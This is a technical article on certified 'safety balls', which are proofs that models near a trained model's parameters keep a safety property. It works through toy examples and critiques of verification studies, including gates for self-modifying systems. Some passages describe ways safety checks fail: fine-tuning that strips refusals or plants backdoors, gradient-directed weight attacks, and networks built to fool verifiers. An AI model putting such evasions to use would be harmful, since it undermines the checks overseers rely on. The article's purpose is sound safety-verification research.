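# Certified safety balls: guarantees that a model's behaviour survives small changes to its parameters

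## Changing a model's parameters, and what a certificate promises

A certified safety ball is a region around the parameters of a trained machine-learning model, together with a proof that every model in that region keeps a stated safety property. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a neural network, most of them are weights, which multiply the inputs to each layer, and most of the rest are constants that the layer adds. Developers and users often change these numbers after a model has passed its safety checks, but the checks strictly apply only to the original numbers. A certified ball extends the result of one check to every model in the region, so nobody has to check each one separately.

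### Parameters as a point, and what moves it

A model's d parameters form a vector θ, which is a point in d-dimensional space. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) includes both a small robot controller with 240 parameters and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion. Once the architecture is fixed, θ determines the model's behaviour. For an input x, the model computes f(x; θ), so changing θ may change the output for the same x.

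A proof needs an exact, checkable statement of what the model must do (the specification) and a set of inputs or scenarios on which it must do it (the operating domain). Scrivens's controller steers a simulated robot across a plane. Its specification is that the robot's centre never enters any of three circular obstacles, and its operating domain is 100 fixed pairs of start and target positions. For the language model, the first safety check consisted of ten adversarial prompts, and a certificate over those ten guarantees nothing about other prompts.

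Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, is the most common way to change a model's parameters. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) writes the fine-tuned parameters as θ' = θ + u, where θ is the original parameters and u is the change to each one. Both *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) review evidence that fine-tuning on benign examples can make a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Filters for toxic training data do little to prevent this, because the examples are not toxic.

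A variant that uses fewer computing resources trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of added low-rank matrices, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Scrivens's adapter for Qwen has 45,056 numbers in each of 28 layers, or 1,261,568 in all, about one for every 6,000 original weights. One can then define the ball in the space of the adapter's numbers, which has far fewer dimensions. But the adapter acts on the model through a product of two matrices, so steps of the same length in the adapter's numbers can change the full weights by different amounts, and a radius in one space does not carry over to the other.

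Other changes involve no training:

- **Rounding.** Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, in which each weight takes one of sixteen values, as Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out.
- **Memory faults.** A flipped bit in memory changes a stored weight. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, describe attackers who cause such flips in hardware.
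- **Direct edits.** Task arithmetic adds to θ the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a general-purpose language model writes a policy's weights itself, from a description in plain language.
- **Self-modification.** Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a system that proposes a series of new parameter vectors for itself, with a gate that accepts or rejects each one.
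- **Tampering.** Whoever controls the fine-tuning can plant a backdoor or strip out the safety training, and *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) notes how hard this is to detect from the final model alone.

A parameter certificate's guarantee holds for any change that keeps the parameters inside the ball, whether an engineer, a cosmic ray or an attacker caused it. The proof must therefore cover the most harmful change of a given size, even when the actual change is mild.

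### Distance, balls and boxes

"Inside" and "size" need a definition of distance. Two are in common use. For a change u = (u₁, …, u_d),

$$\|u\|_2=\sqrt{u_1^2+\dots+u_d^2},\qquad \|u\|_\infty=\max_i |u_i|.$$

The 2-norm measures straight-line distance, and the largest-entry norm measures how far the parameter that moved most has moved. A parameter ball of radius r around a centre θ₀ is the set of all θ with ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ r in the chosen norm. With two parameters, the 2-norm ball is a disc and the largest-entry ball is a square. A parameter box generalises the square by giving each parameter its own lower and upper limit.

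A toy model with two parameters has the score s(x; θ) = θ₁x + θ₂. The specification is that the score stays above zero for every x from 0 to 1. The score is a straight line in x, so a model is safe exactly when the score is positive at both ends, which means θ₂ > 0 and θ₁ + θ₂ > 0. The centre θ₀ = (−1, 3) scores 3 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, so it is safe. The nearest failure is at (−2, 2), where the score at x = 1 drops to zero. Each parameter has moved by 1, so the distance is 1 in the largest-entry norm and √2 ≈ 1.41 in the 2-norm. A ball of any smaller radius in the same norm is safe. A box can extend much further upward, because both parameters can increase without limit as long as θ₁ stays above −2 and θ₂ above 2.

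The gap between the norms can widen as d grows. If every number in Scrivens's Qwen adapter changes by 0.001, the largest-entry distance is 0.001, but the 2-norm distance is 0.001 × √1,261,568 ≈ 1.12. If only one number changes by 0.001, both distances are 0.001. A radius therefore means very little unless the norm is also stated.

### Nearby inputs and nearby models

Most work on certified robustness holds the model still and varies the input. The worry there is adversarial examples, inputs with small deliberate alterations that make a classifier go wrong. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, set out the problem: given a model and an input x₀, prove that every x within distance ε of x₀ receives the correct label. Let s(x; θ) now be any score that is positive exactly when the specification holds. The two questions are then

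$$\text{inputs:}\quad \forall x \text{ with } \|x-x_0\|\le\varepsilon:\ s(x;\theta_0)>0$$

$$\text{parameters:}\quad \forall \theta \text{ with } \|\theta-\theta_0\|\le r,\ \forall x\in D:\ s(x;\theta)>0$$

where D is the operating domain. Scrivens puts the contrast in words, as "Is this network safe on all inputs?" against "Are all *nearby* networks safe?" The first phrase is too generous, since input verification of this kind covers only inputs near x₀. Parameter verification has the matching limit: it covers nearby models on the inputs in D and is silent about a prompt outside D. Neither guarantee implies the other.

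The two "for all"s in the second line can go in either order, but the radius has to come before both, so that one r works for every θ in the ball and every x in D. It is a weaker claim that each x has some radius of its own. For a finite list of inputs, the smallest of these radii works for every input, but for an infinite domain the radii may shrink towards zero, so that no positive radius works for every input.

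In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues compute a certified radius for one image at a time. When they use these radii to guide rounding, they usually take the median over 100 training images. This is a sensible engineering choice and improved the accuracy of the rounded networks, but the median is larger than the certified radius for roughly half of those images, so it is not a certificate for the whole set.

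Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead require every model in the region to keep its *average* loss over inputs below a limit. In their experiments, the loss is one minus accuracy. Two models in such a region may fail on different inputs, provided neither fails too often. That might be acceptable for a content filter, but for a robot near a wall one would want a guarantee that covers every input. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses this stricter form, requiring every policy in its certified box to choose a safe action in every state where an unsafe one exists.

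The mathematics is also harder for parameter changes than for input changes, because an input enters the network only at the first layer, while every layer has weights. If two successive layers both change, the output includes a term that multiplies the two changes together. Weng and colleagues identify this coupling as the main complication.

### Tests, certificates, and the words "sound" and "complete"

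One alternative to a proof is to test some nearby models. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) did this for four chat models, moving the weights along random directions and measuring how often attacks succeeded. It found a "safety basin" around each model in which safety held up. *AsFT* (2025) later defined the basin as the set of points along two random directions, within fixed limits, where the attack success rate stays below a threshold. The basin is useful for comparing models, but it is defined only on a two-dimensional slice of a space with billions of dimensions, and it gives no bound on the attack success rate outside that slice.

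The toy model shows how random tests can miss a failure. At a 2-norm distance of 1.5 from the centre, which is slightly too far to be safe, about 11% of directions lead to an unsafe model. Twenty random tries would miss all of them about one time in ten. With 240 parameters and the same geometry, a single flat boundary at the same relative distance, the unsafe share of directions falls below one in 10¹¹⁴. Random sampling would almost never find the failure, but an attacker who followed the gradient of the score would reach it directly.

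Real models show a similar effect. Kaya found that Llama-3.2-3B, a small chat model, complied with 45.0% of held-out jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% after 4-bit rounding. The rounding made the model more cautious overall (it also refused more benign requests). Kaya then applied other errors of the same size. Shuffled and Gaussian versions shifted behaviour by close to zero on average, while reversing the sign of the real error reversed the sign of the shift. The study covers only three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, but here the average effect of random changes would clearly have been almost no help in predicting the effect of the particular change that users receive.

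In logic, a proof method is sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement (*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) observes that a search for failures that answers "safe" whenever it finds none is complete but not sound, because it never rejects a safe case but may well pass an unsafe one. A certification method may fail to certify a safe case, but it must never certify an unsafe one. In the toy model, a method that certifies a 2-norm radius of 0.5 is sound but incomplete, and one that certifies 1.5 is unsound.

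Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a ball of radius zero is always a valid certificate if the centre meets the specification. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention this trivial case before looking for the largest region they can find. But completeness is hard to achieve. For input robustness, Li and colleagues report that complete verification is NP-complete, and that unless P = NP no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the true radius. Practical methods therefore compute a lower bound, whether they divide a safety margin by a bound on sensitivity or push intervals of parameter values through the network. A model outside the certified radius may still be safe, but the method has not proved it.

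Some papers use "soundness" more loosely. Scrivens reports "100% soundness" after all 200 models drawn at random from a ball passed the safety check. At 95% confidence, this test result is compatible with up to about 1.5% of such draws failing. Scrivens's companion paper uses the strict definition, under which every model the gate accepts is safe.

A certificate can also be conditional, meaning that its proof is valid only if some estimated quantity is truly an upper bound. This quantity is usually the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a score can change per unit of change in the parameters. Scrivens derives such limits mathematically for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters. For the language model, he estimates them from measurements and multiplies by a safety factor, so the guarantee depends on those measurements even if the rest of the proof is correct.

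The model on paper also differs from the program that runs. Proofs usually treat the network as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round at every step, so the order of operations matters. In double precision, rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit such differences to behave one way in theory and another in deployment, and these networks fooled every verifier the team tested.

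### A short history

Work on certification began with changes to a model's inputs. In 2017 Reluplex and related solvers proved exact properties of small networks. Faster approximate methods followed, and in 2020 Li and colleagues benchmarked more than twenty approaches. That year Weng and colleagues, motivated by rounding and hardware fault attacks, adapted one family of these methods to changes in weights. In 2021 Tsai and colleagues gave explicit formulas for how much changes in one, several or all layers can shift the gap between two classes' scores, and used them as a penalty during training. Anisimov and colleagues trace a parallel line of work that certified regions of parameters for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers.

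The application to models that keep changing is newer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed certified regions for model updates in December 2025, Scrivens proposed balls as gates for self-modifying systems in March 2026, and Anisimov and colleagues brought certified boxes to reinforcement learning in April 2026. The same month, *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* presented cryptographic proofs that show, without revealing the weights, that a released model differs from a trusted one only by a change of limited norm, rank or sparsity. Such a proof can establish that a model lies within a given distance of the original, but not whether the models within that distance are safe, which is the question a certified ball answers.

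## The basic guarantee: safety margin divided by sensitivity

The simplest certificate is the radius m/L. The margin m is the gap between the centre model's score and the value at which the specification fails, and the Lipschitz constant L bounds the score's sensitivity. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same division to certify classifiers against altered inputs, and Scrivens applies it to parameters.

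### The theorem and its proof

Let s(x; θ) again be a score that is positive only when the specification holds. Suppose that

$$s(x;\theta_0)\ge m>0\quad\text{for every }x\in D,$$

$$|s(x;\theta)-s(x;\theta_0)|\le L\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|\quad\text{for every }x\in D\text{ and every }\theta\text{ in the ball.}$$

Then every model closer to θ₀ than r = m/L is safe on the whole operating domain D. The proof takes one line:

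$$s(x;\theta)\;\ge\; s(x;\theta_0)-L\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|\;\ge\; m-L\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|\;>\;m-L\cdot\frac{m}{L}=0.$$

The theorem covers only models strictly closer than m/L to the centre, because a model at exactly that distance could score zero. A Lipschitz constant usually limits how much the score can change between any two parameter vectors, relative to the distance between them. The proof uses this limit only between each model and the centre, and this weaker condition sometimes allows a smaller L.

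Neither m nor L means much alone, because multiplying the score by ten multiplies both by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues make the same point about changes to inputs. An ordinary network can have a much larger margin than one built to have a small L, yet a much smaller input change can eliminate that margin.

### A linear example

Suppose a model describes each prompt by two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and refuses when w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. The parameters are the weights w. Changing them by u changes the score by u·x, which is never larger than ‖u‖‖x‖ in the 2-norm (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the sensitivity on prompt i is ‖xᵢ‖. With the centre at w₀ = (2, 1) and three prompts that the model must refuse:

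| Prompt | x | Margin mᵢ | Sensitivity ‖xᵢ‖ | mᵢ/‖xᵢ‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (3, −4) | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The certified radius is the smallest entry in the last column, 0.4. Prompt C has the smallest margin, but B sets the radius because its score is five times as sensitive as C's. Using the smallest m and the largest L for the whole list would give 1/5 = 0.2, which is sound but only half as large.

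In this model, the radius 0.4 is also exact. The most harmful change points directly against x, and for B the change of length 0.4 in that direction is u = (−0.24, 0.32). The new weights (1.76, 1.32) give B a score of 3 × 1.76 − 4 × 1.32 = 0, so no larger ball is safe. If the size of a change is measured by its largest absolute entry instead, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of x's entries, and the radius becomes 2/7 ≈ 0.29.

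Linear models also have an exact radius for input changes, as Brau and colleagues note, found by dividing the margin by ‖w‖ instead of ‖x‖. For B, this radius is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89, more than twice the parameter radius. Multiplying both weights by ten would multiply the parameter radius by ten without changing any decision, so a parameter radius needs to be judged relative to the size of the weights.

### A ball around a robot controller

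Scrivens's 240-parameter robot controller is a recurrent network with 12 hidden units. Its score is its clearance, the smallest distance between the robot's path and any obstacle across the 100 listed pairs of start and target. If no point on the path moves by more than a given distance, the score falls by at most that distance.

Scrivens searched 5,000 random initialisations and found a best margin of 0.3260. To estimate L, he changed the parameters in 300 ways (250 random changes at five scales and 50 along single axes), took the largest slope, and multiplied it by a safety factor of 2.5. This gave L = 44.57, so

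$$r=\frac{0.3260}{44.57}\approx 0.00731.$$

Spread evenly over 240 parameters, that distance allows each to change by about 0.0005. The certificate is conditional because L comes from measurements. The radius also depends heavily on the centre and the estimate of L. For another controller of the same size, Scrivens's companion paper reports L = 13.75 and r = 0.0208. Those figures imply a margin of about 0.286, so the radius is nearly three times as large even though the margin is smaller.

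The ball leaves out many safe models. Random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter have a typical length of 0.155, or 21 times the radius. Scrivens reports that about 19% of these changes leave a safe controller safe, but the norm check would reject practically all of them. The check is much faster than the simulation, though, taking 0.01 milliseconds instead of 410.

Scrivens also reports that the gate accepted all 500 proposals in a self-improvement run. The proposals had a standard deviation of 0.00033 and a typical length of 0.0051. If each had started from the last accepted one, the random walk would probably have left the ball by the third step. The proposals must therefore have been separate small changes to the same centre, so the run shows that the gate accepts small changes, but not that a system can improve for 500 steps inside one ball.

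### Verifying the centre

The theorem guarantees that nearby models are safe only if the model at the centre of the ball is safe. Brau and colleagues make the same point about changes to inputs, where a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and a confidently wrong model stays wrong throughout the certified region. The radius is also proportional to the margin, so if the true margin is half of what the developer measured, the true radius is half of what the developer calculated.

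Running each of the 100 listed pairs once verifies the centre for the simulated robot, because the simulator is deterministic. A language model that always picks its most likely next token also needs only one run per listed prompt, plus a reliable judge of the replies. But chat models usually sample their replies at random, and a few harmless samples cannot rule out a 1% chance of a harmful reply.

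*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed limits on the probability of an acceptable reply. It grows a tree of partial replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a fixed procedure marks each complete reply as acceptable or not. The total probability of the accepted replies is a lower limit, and one minus the total probability of the rejected replies is an upper limit, no matter when the program stops.

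A certificate needs a lower limit on the safety margin, because it must not overestimate that margin. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead computes a lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that such a limit can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

Many models would fail a safety specification even before their parameters change. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text, wrapping requests in adversarial system prompts. They called a context risky if the probability of an acceptable reply fell below a chosen threshold. For every model and task, at least 42% of the contexts were risky, with 95% confidence. If a specification covers one of those contexts, the safety margin is not positive and there is no ball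 to certify.

### Sensitivity over the whole ball

The limit L must hold everywhere in the ball, but the size of the ball depends on L. Using the slope at the centre as L avoids this circularity but can give an unsound radius. For example, a two-layer network with one weight per layer has the output θ₁θ₂ for the input 1. If the output must stay below 3, the score is s = 3 − θ₁θ₂. At the centre (1, 1), the margin is 2 and the slope is √2, which gives a radius of 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. But the model (1.8, 1.8) is only 1.13 away and has an output of 3.24. The radius is too large because the slope increases as the weights grow.

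The repair is to choose a radius R first, prove a limit L_R that holds for every model within R of the centre, and then take

$$r=\min\!\left(R,\ \frac{m}{L_R}\right).$$

Any model closer than r lies within R, so L_R applies to it and the proof holds. A small R leaves some of the margin unused because the certificate stops at R, while a large R includes steeper regions, which raises L_R and lowers m/L_R. The best R satisfies R = m/L_R, and a developer can find it by bisection.

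In the two-layer example, the steepest slope within distance R of the centre is √2 + R, and solving R(√2 + R) = 2 gives a certified radius of 0.874. If we compare each model only with the centre, the score falls by an average of at most √2 + R/2 per unit of distance between them. Using this smaller bound raises the certified radius to 1.035, which is the exact distance to the nearest failure, at (√3, √3).

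Language models have the same structure, because their attention layers, which let each word draw on earlier ones, multiply two weight matrices. The slope with respect to one matrix grows with the size of the other, so no single L can hold over the whole parameter space, and some R is needed.

In Scrivens's test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the ball's radius was set by R rather than by m/L. He trained a LoRA adapter with 147,456 parameters and called a model safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. The margin m was 16.31 and the estimated L was 0.168, so m/L was about 97. But he had measured slopes only for changes up to half the length of the adapter's parameter vector, so he capped the radius there, at 2.53.

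All 50 random models inside the ball passed, and the margin never fell below 16.26. The largest observed drop was 0.05, while L allows a drop of 0.43 at the edge of the ball. The bound therefore seems loose, although Scrivens takes the result as a sign that it is tight. The random samples may have missed a direction in which the margin falls much faster.

### A score that does not jump

A natural safety score for a language model is its refusal rate over a list of harmful prompts. With ten prompts, the rate can change only in steps of 0.1. Where one reply flips from refusal to compliance, the rate drops by 0.1 over an arbitrarily short distance in parameter space, so the change per unit of distance has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues note more generally that every Lipschitz function is continuous and a classifier's decision jumps, so only the score behind the decision can have a Lipschitz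 constant.

The theorem compares models only with the centre, and the refusal rate may be flat nearby. So if the nearest flip is at distance ρ, 1/ρ is still a valid constant. But computing it requires ρ, which is the distance the certificate is supposed to find. Measuring the slope does not help either, because it is zero for every test change shorter than ρ. The language-model test in Scrivens's empirical paper seems to have this problem. Its margin of 1.0 looks like the share of ten prompts passed, since the corresponding figure in a run with 50 prompts was 0.98.

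#### Greedy decoding

A better score uses the language model's logits, the numbers it gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before choosing one. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. If the preceding text is held fixed, the logits change continuously with the parameters, and so does the gap between the chosen token's logit and the next highest.

Suppose the centre answers a prompt with the refusal y₁, …, y_T. Feed this same text to a changed model and let g_t(θ) be the gap between y_t and the best alternative at step t. Define

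$$s(x;\theta)=\min_{1\le t\le T} g_t(\theta).$$

If this score is positive, the changed model gives exactly the same reply as the centre. It picks y₁ because g₁ > 0. It then continues from the same text as the centre did, so it picks y₂ because g₂ > 0, and so on to the end. This argument depends on the fixed text, because once a model picks a different token, it continues from a different text and the remaining gaps no longer describe what it will write.

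The margin is the smallest gap over all steps and all listed prompts. A three-token refusal with gaps of 4.0, 0.6 and 2.5 has a margin of 0.6. If each gap changes by at most 20 per unit of distance, the radius is 0.6/20 = 0.03. If the known constant instead limits the change in the whole logit vector in the 2-norm, multiplying that constant by √2 gives the limit for each gap, because the two logits can move in opposite directions.

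In practice the gaps can be extremely small. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in two 16-bit number formats. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats, depending on the model and task. The small model TinyLlama diverged on 59 of 100 maths problems. At the measured step, the median gap was about 0.00001 for those 59 problems and 5.9 for the problems where the outputs agreed. The gap was exactly zero for 30 of the 59, which gives a radius of zero.

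Rounding errors can change a model's answers, especially at low precision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that more than 90% of one model's maths answers diverged between hardware configurations in a 16-bit format, but only 2.2% did in 32 bits. A certificate should therefore subtract rounding error from the margin. If rounding can shift the score by up to e, it may have raised the centre's measured margin by e and may lower the changed model's score by another e, so the radius is (m − 2e)/L.

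Training can widen the gaps, but it does not reliably widen the smallest ones. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* describes a 2026 experiment that penalised small gaps during training. Divergence on maths problems fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, while accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. However, the median gap at the remaining flips was still 0.125. The certificate depends on the smallest gap, so this kind of improvement may not enlarge the ball at all.

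Requiring identical text is also much stricter than requiring safe text. On a set of coding problems, Du and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the same tokens in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but the two versions of the code had the same pass-or-fail result 97.6% of the time. Similarly, a reworded refusal is probably still a refusal. Certifying only the refusal's opening words would leave fewer gaps to account for, but a reply may open with an apology and then comply.

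#### Sampled decoding

When the model samples its tokens, the score can be a probability. Let P(x; θ) be the total probability of all acceptable replies to prompt x, up to a fixed maximum length. Each reply's probability is a product of token probabilities, which change continuously with the logits, so P does too. If the specification requires P to be at least some threshold, the margin is P at the centre minus that threshold.

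The sensitivity follows from the logits. If no logit changes by more than δ, the logarithm of any token's probability changes by at most 2δ. A reply of at most T tokens then becomes more probable by at most a factor of e^{2Tδ}, and adding up the harmful replies gives

$$P_{\text{harm}}(x;\theta)\le e^{2T\delta}\,P_{\text{harm}}(x;\theta_0).$$

Suppose the model at the centre gives a harmful reply with probability 3%, the limit is 10%, and replies have at most 100 tokens. The probability must grow by a factor of less than 10/3, which allows each logit to change by about 0.006. Dividing 0.006 by the logits' Lipschitz constant gives the radius. If replies can have 1,000 tokens, each logit can change by only about 0.0006.

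Sampling removes the problem of exact ties, but the limit on the logits must now hold after every text the model might write, not just after one reference reply. The model divides the logits by the sampling temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature magnifies every change. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, where the jumps return, and the bound becomes useless.

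Either way, a checker must decide which replies are harmful. Wadhwa and colleagues' guarantees are relative to whatever checker the user picks. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, allow for a checker that makes mistakes. They show that a measured harmless rate above one half is still a valid lower limit on the true rate if the checker's error rate is below one half. Their proof assumes that the checker mislabels harmful and harmless replies at the same rate. If a checker instead missed 40% of harmful replies and never raised a false alarm, the measured harm rate would be 3% when the true rate was 5%.

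### Prompts that are not on the list

A model can keep every listed refusal and still fail outside the operating domain. Suppose the linear example has a third feature, which is 1 for prompts in a language that no listed prompt uses and 0 otherwise, and the centre is (2, 1, 0.1). Prompts A, B and C have a zero in third place, so their scores and the certified radius of 0.4 stay the same. An unlisted prompt (0, 0, 1) scores 0.1, so the centre refuses it. Lowering the third weight to −0.1 moves the model by 0.2, which keeps it inside the ball and leaves its scores on A, B and C unchanged, but it now complies with the unlisted prompt.

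Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) prove in *Flat oceans* that some weight changes, however large, leave a network's outputs on a given list of inputs exactly unchanged. A change to a layer's weights has this property if it adds zero to the layer's output for every feature vector the layer receives from those inputs. For example, ten prompt-and-reply pairs of 50 tokens each produce at most 500 such vectors. If the layer takes in 3,584 features, the weights of each of its output units can change in at least 3,084 independent directions, 86% of the total, without affecting the network's outputs on those pairs.

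Longer lists help. In Lanzillotta and Hofmann's handwritten-digit classifiers, 10,000 images left only 0 to 7% of the weight directions in the second and third layers free in this exact sense. Some other directions had no first-order effect on the outputs, and 94 to 99% of those in the hidden layers still had none when the team doubled the number of images. This is encouraging for ordinary inputs similar to the listed ones, but it is little evidence about prompts that an attacker has searched for.

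Scrivens acknowledges the restriction and compares it with safety standards for aircraft software and cars, which also certify a system for defined conditions. The certified conditions can be narrow, however. The robot moves in a 20-by-20 square. Suppose the entire margin were used to cover new starting points, with none left for parameter changes. Moving the start by some distance moves the beginning of the path by the same distance, so a bound based on the path's movement could reach at most 0.326 from each listed start. A hundred discs of that radius cover at most about 8% of the square, and this doesn't account for varying the targets.

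If inputs may also be adversarial, the margin has to pay for both kinds of change. Let an attacker move each listed input by up to ε, and let K limit how fast the centre's score changes with the input. The radius becomes

$$r=\frac{m-K\varepsilon}{L},$$

where L must now hold for all the altered inputs too. For prompt B with ε = 0.1, K is √5 and L rises from 5 to 5.1, so the radius falls from 0.4 to 0.348. (The exact value is 0.356, because the worst input change and the worst parameter change do not quite line up.) If Kε reaches m, there may be no ball at all.

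This works for images or sensor readings, where small changes make sense. Seferis and colleagues hold the text prompt fixed and certify that a model's verdict survives any small alteration of the accompanying image. Someone attacking a chat model through text can write a different prompt, and no useful ε covers that change. The domain would have to include every prompt the attacker could write, and the developer would have to verify the centre on all of them. Brau and colleagues also point out that standard attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant with respect to their inputs, and that nobody has certified a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, at radii comparable to those for image networks.

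### Unchanged safety, changed behaviour

The theorem limits only how far one score can fall. A model inside a ball certified for refusals may still become worse at arithmetic, change its tone or forget facts. A certificate based on greedy token gaps guarantees more, because it keeps the listed replies the same word for word, but it does not constrain any other replies.

This freedom makes a ball useful to someone who wants to keep training. Scrivens took 200 gradient-guided steps inside one controller's ball and raised its performance score from 0.2287 to 0.2355, about 3%. No accepted model failed the safety check. By the end, the controller had moved 95% of the way to the edge, where the theorem guarantees only 5% of the original margin. The actual margin may be larger, but it would have to be measured again to find out.

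## Measuring or proving how sensitive behaviour is to the parameters

A certificate of the form m/L is only as reliable as its value for L. A developer can estimate L by changing the parameters and measuring the effect, or prove an upper limit from the network's equations. Measurements tend to underestimate L, which makes the certified ball too large. Proven limits are too high, often by so much that the ball is too small to be useful.

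### Why random changes miss the steepest slope

A smooth score changes almost linearly close to the centre. Let g be its gradient at the centre, the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter. The slope along a unit vector u is g·u, which reaches its maximum, ‖g‖, when u points along g. Any Lipschitz constant L that holds throughout a ball around the centre must therefore be at least ‖g‖.

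A random direction almost never points along g. Its components along d perpendicular axes have squares that add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each squared component averages 1/d. The slope along a random direction therefore has a typical size of ‖g‖/√d. When d is large, these slopes closely follow a normal distribution, and the largest of N normal draws is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations from the mean. The steepest slope that N random probes find is therefore about

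$$\|g\|\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}.$$

Scrivens's largest controller has 17,408 parameters, and he used 220 probes, 200 of them random and 20 along single axes. For these numbers the formula gives 0.025‖g‖, 40 times too low. Multiplying by his safety factor of 2.5 still leaves L 16 times too low. The single-axis probes don't help much, because each measures one entry of g, which is also about ‖g‖/√d unless a few entries are much larger than the rest. Adding more probes doesn't help much either, because N appears only inside a logarithm. A million probes would still give a value 25 times too low before the safety factor.

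The controller's score is more complicated than this because it depends on a whole path, and every point on the path gives a probe another chance to hit a steep direction. But even if both coordinates at all 200 time steps of all 50 test runs were independent scores with equally steep gradients, the estimate would still be about 24 times too low.

One of Scrivens's comparisons seems to show this effect. For a 240-parameter controller, he estimated L for all the parameters together and got 14.4. He then estimated it separately for each group of parameters and took the square root of the sum of the squares, which gave 33.7, a figure he describes as 2.3 times too conservative. For a single smooth score the two should agree exactly, because a gradient's squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts. But random probes come closer to the steepest slope in a small group than in the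 full space. The controller has five natural groups (three weight matrices, the constants and the time constants), and if the gradient were spread evenly across the parameters, this effect alone would raise the estimate by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.2. The real gradient is less even, so the close match to 2.3 is partly luck.

Random safety tests inside the ball have the same weakness. Suppose the score is linear and the radius is 16 times too large at d = 17,408. A random model at the edge of the ball is then unsafe only if its component along the direction of steepest descent exceeds 8.2 standard deviations, which happens about once in 10¹⁶ draws. All of Scrivens's random models passed at every controller size, and they all passed again when he varied the safety factor from 1 to 4. Since the models pass even with a factor of 1, these tests can't show that 2.5 is enough.

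Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of moving parameters in random and worst-case directions in three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in random directions with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter, a total distance of roughly 870. With 99% confidence, over 90% of such directions left its safety score unchanged. They then used gradients to search for the most damaging direction. Every ability they measured, including safety, had collapsed by the smallest step they plotted in that direction. The regions where scores stayed flat appeared mainly with pass-or-fail scores, while scores based on the probability of a given text changed smoothly, which is another reason to certify a smooth score.

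Following the gradient is a much better way to look for failures. Backpropagation, the method used in training, computes all d slopes at once with about as much computation as a few evaluations of the score. Tsai and colleagues used it to build a 200-step attack, in which each step moves every weight in the direction that raises the loss, then clips it back into the allowed box. Digit classifiers with ordinary training were fragile against this attack. Scrivens lists the lack of adversarial changes as a limitation of his study. However, a certificate needs an upper bound on L, and even a good search gives only a lower bound.

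### Multiplying through the layers

The standard proof follows a change through the network. Changing a layer's weight matrix by ΔW changes that layer's output by at most ‖ΔW‖ times the length of the vector entering the layer. Each later layer can stretch this difference by at most its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can lengthen a vector. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, don't stretch differences at all. If z_{k−1} is the vector entering layer k, the sensitivity to that layer's weights is at most

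$$\|z_{k-1}\|\prod_{j>k}\|W_j\|.$$

For example, take a three-layer ReLU network with the input x = (1, 1). W₁ leaves both features unchanged, W₂ multiplies the first by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, and the output weights are v = (0.25, 1). The features are (1, 1) after the first layer and (4, 1) after the second, so the score is 0.25 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 2.

| Layer | Length of incoming vector | Stretch by later layers | Product bound | True slope at the centre |
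|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 1.41 | 4 × 1.03 | 5.83 | 2.00 |
| W₂ | 1.41 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| v | 4.12 | 1 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| All together | | | 7.29 | 4.81 |

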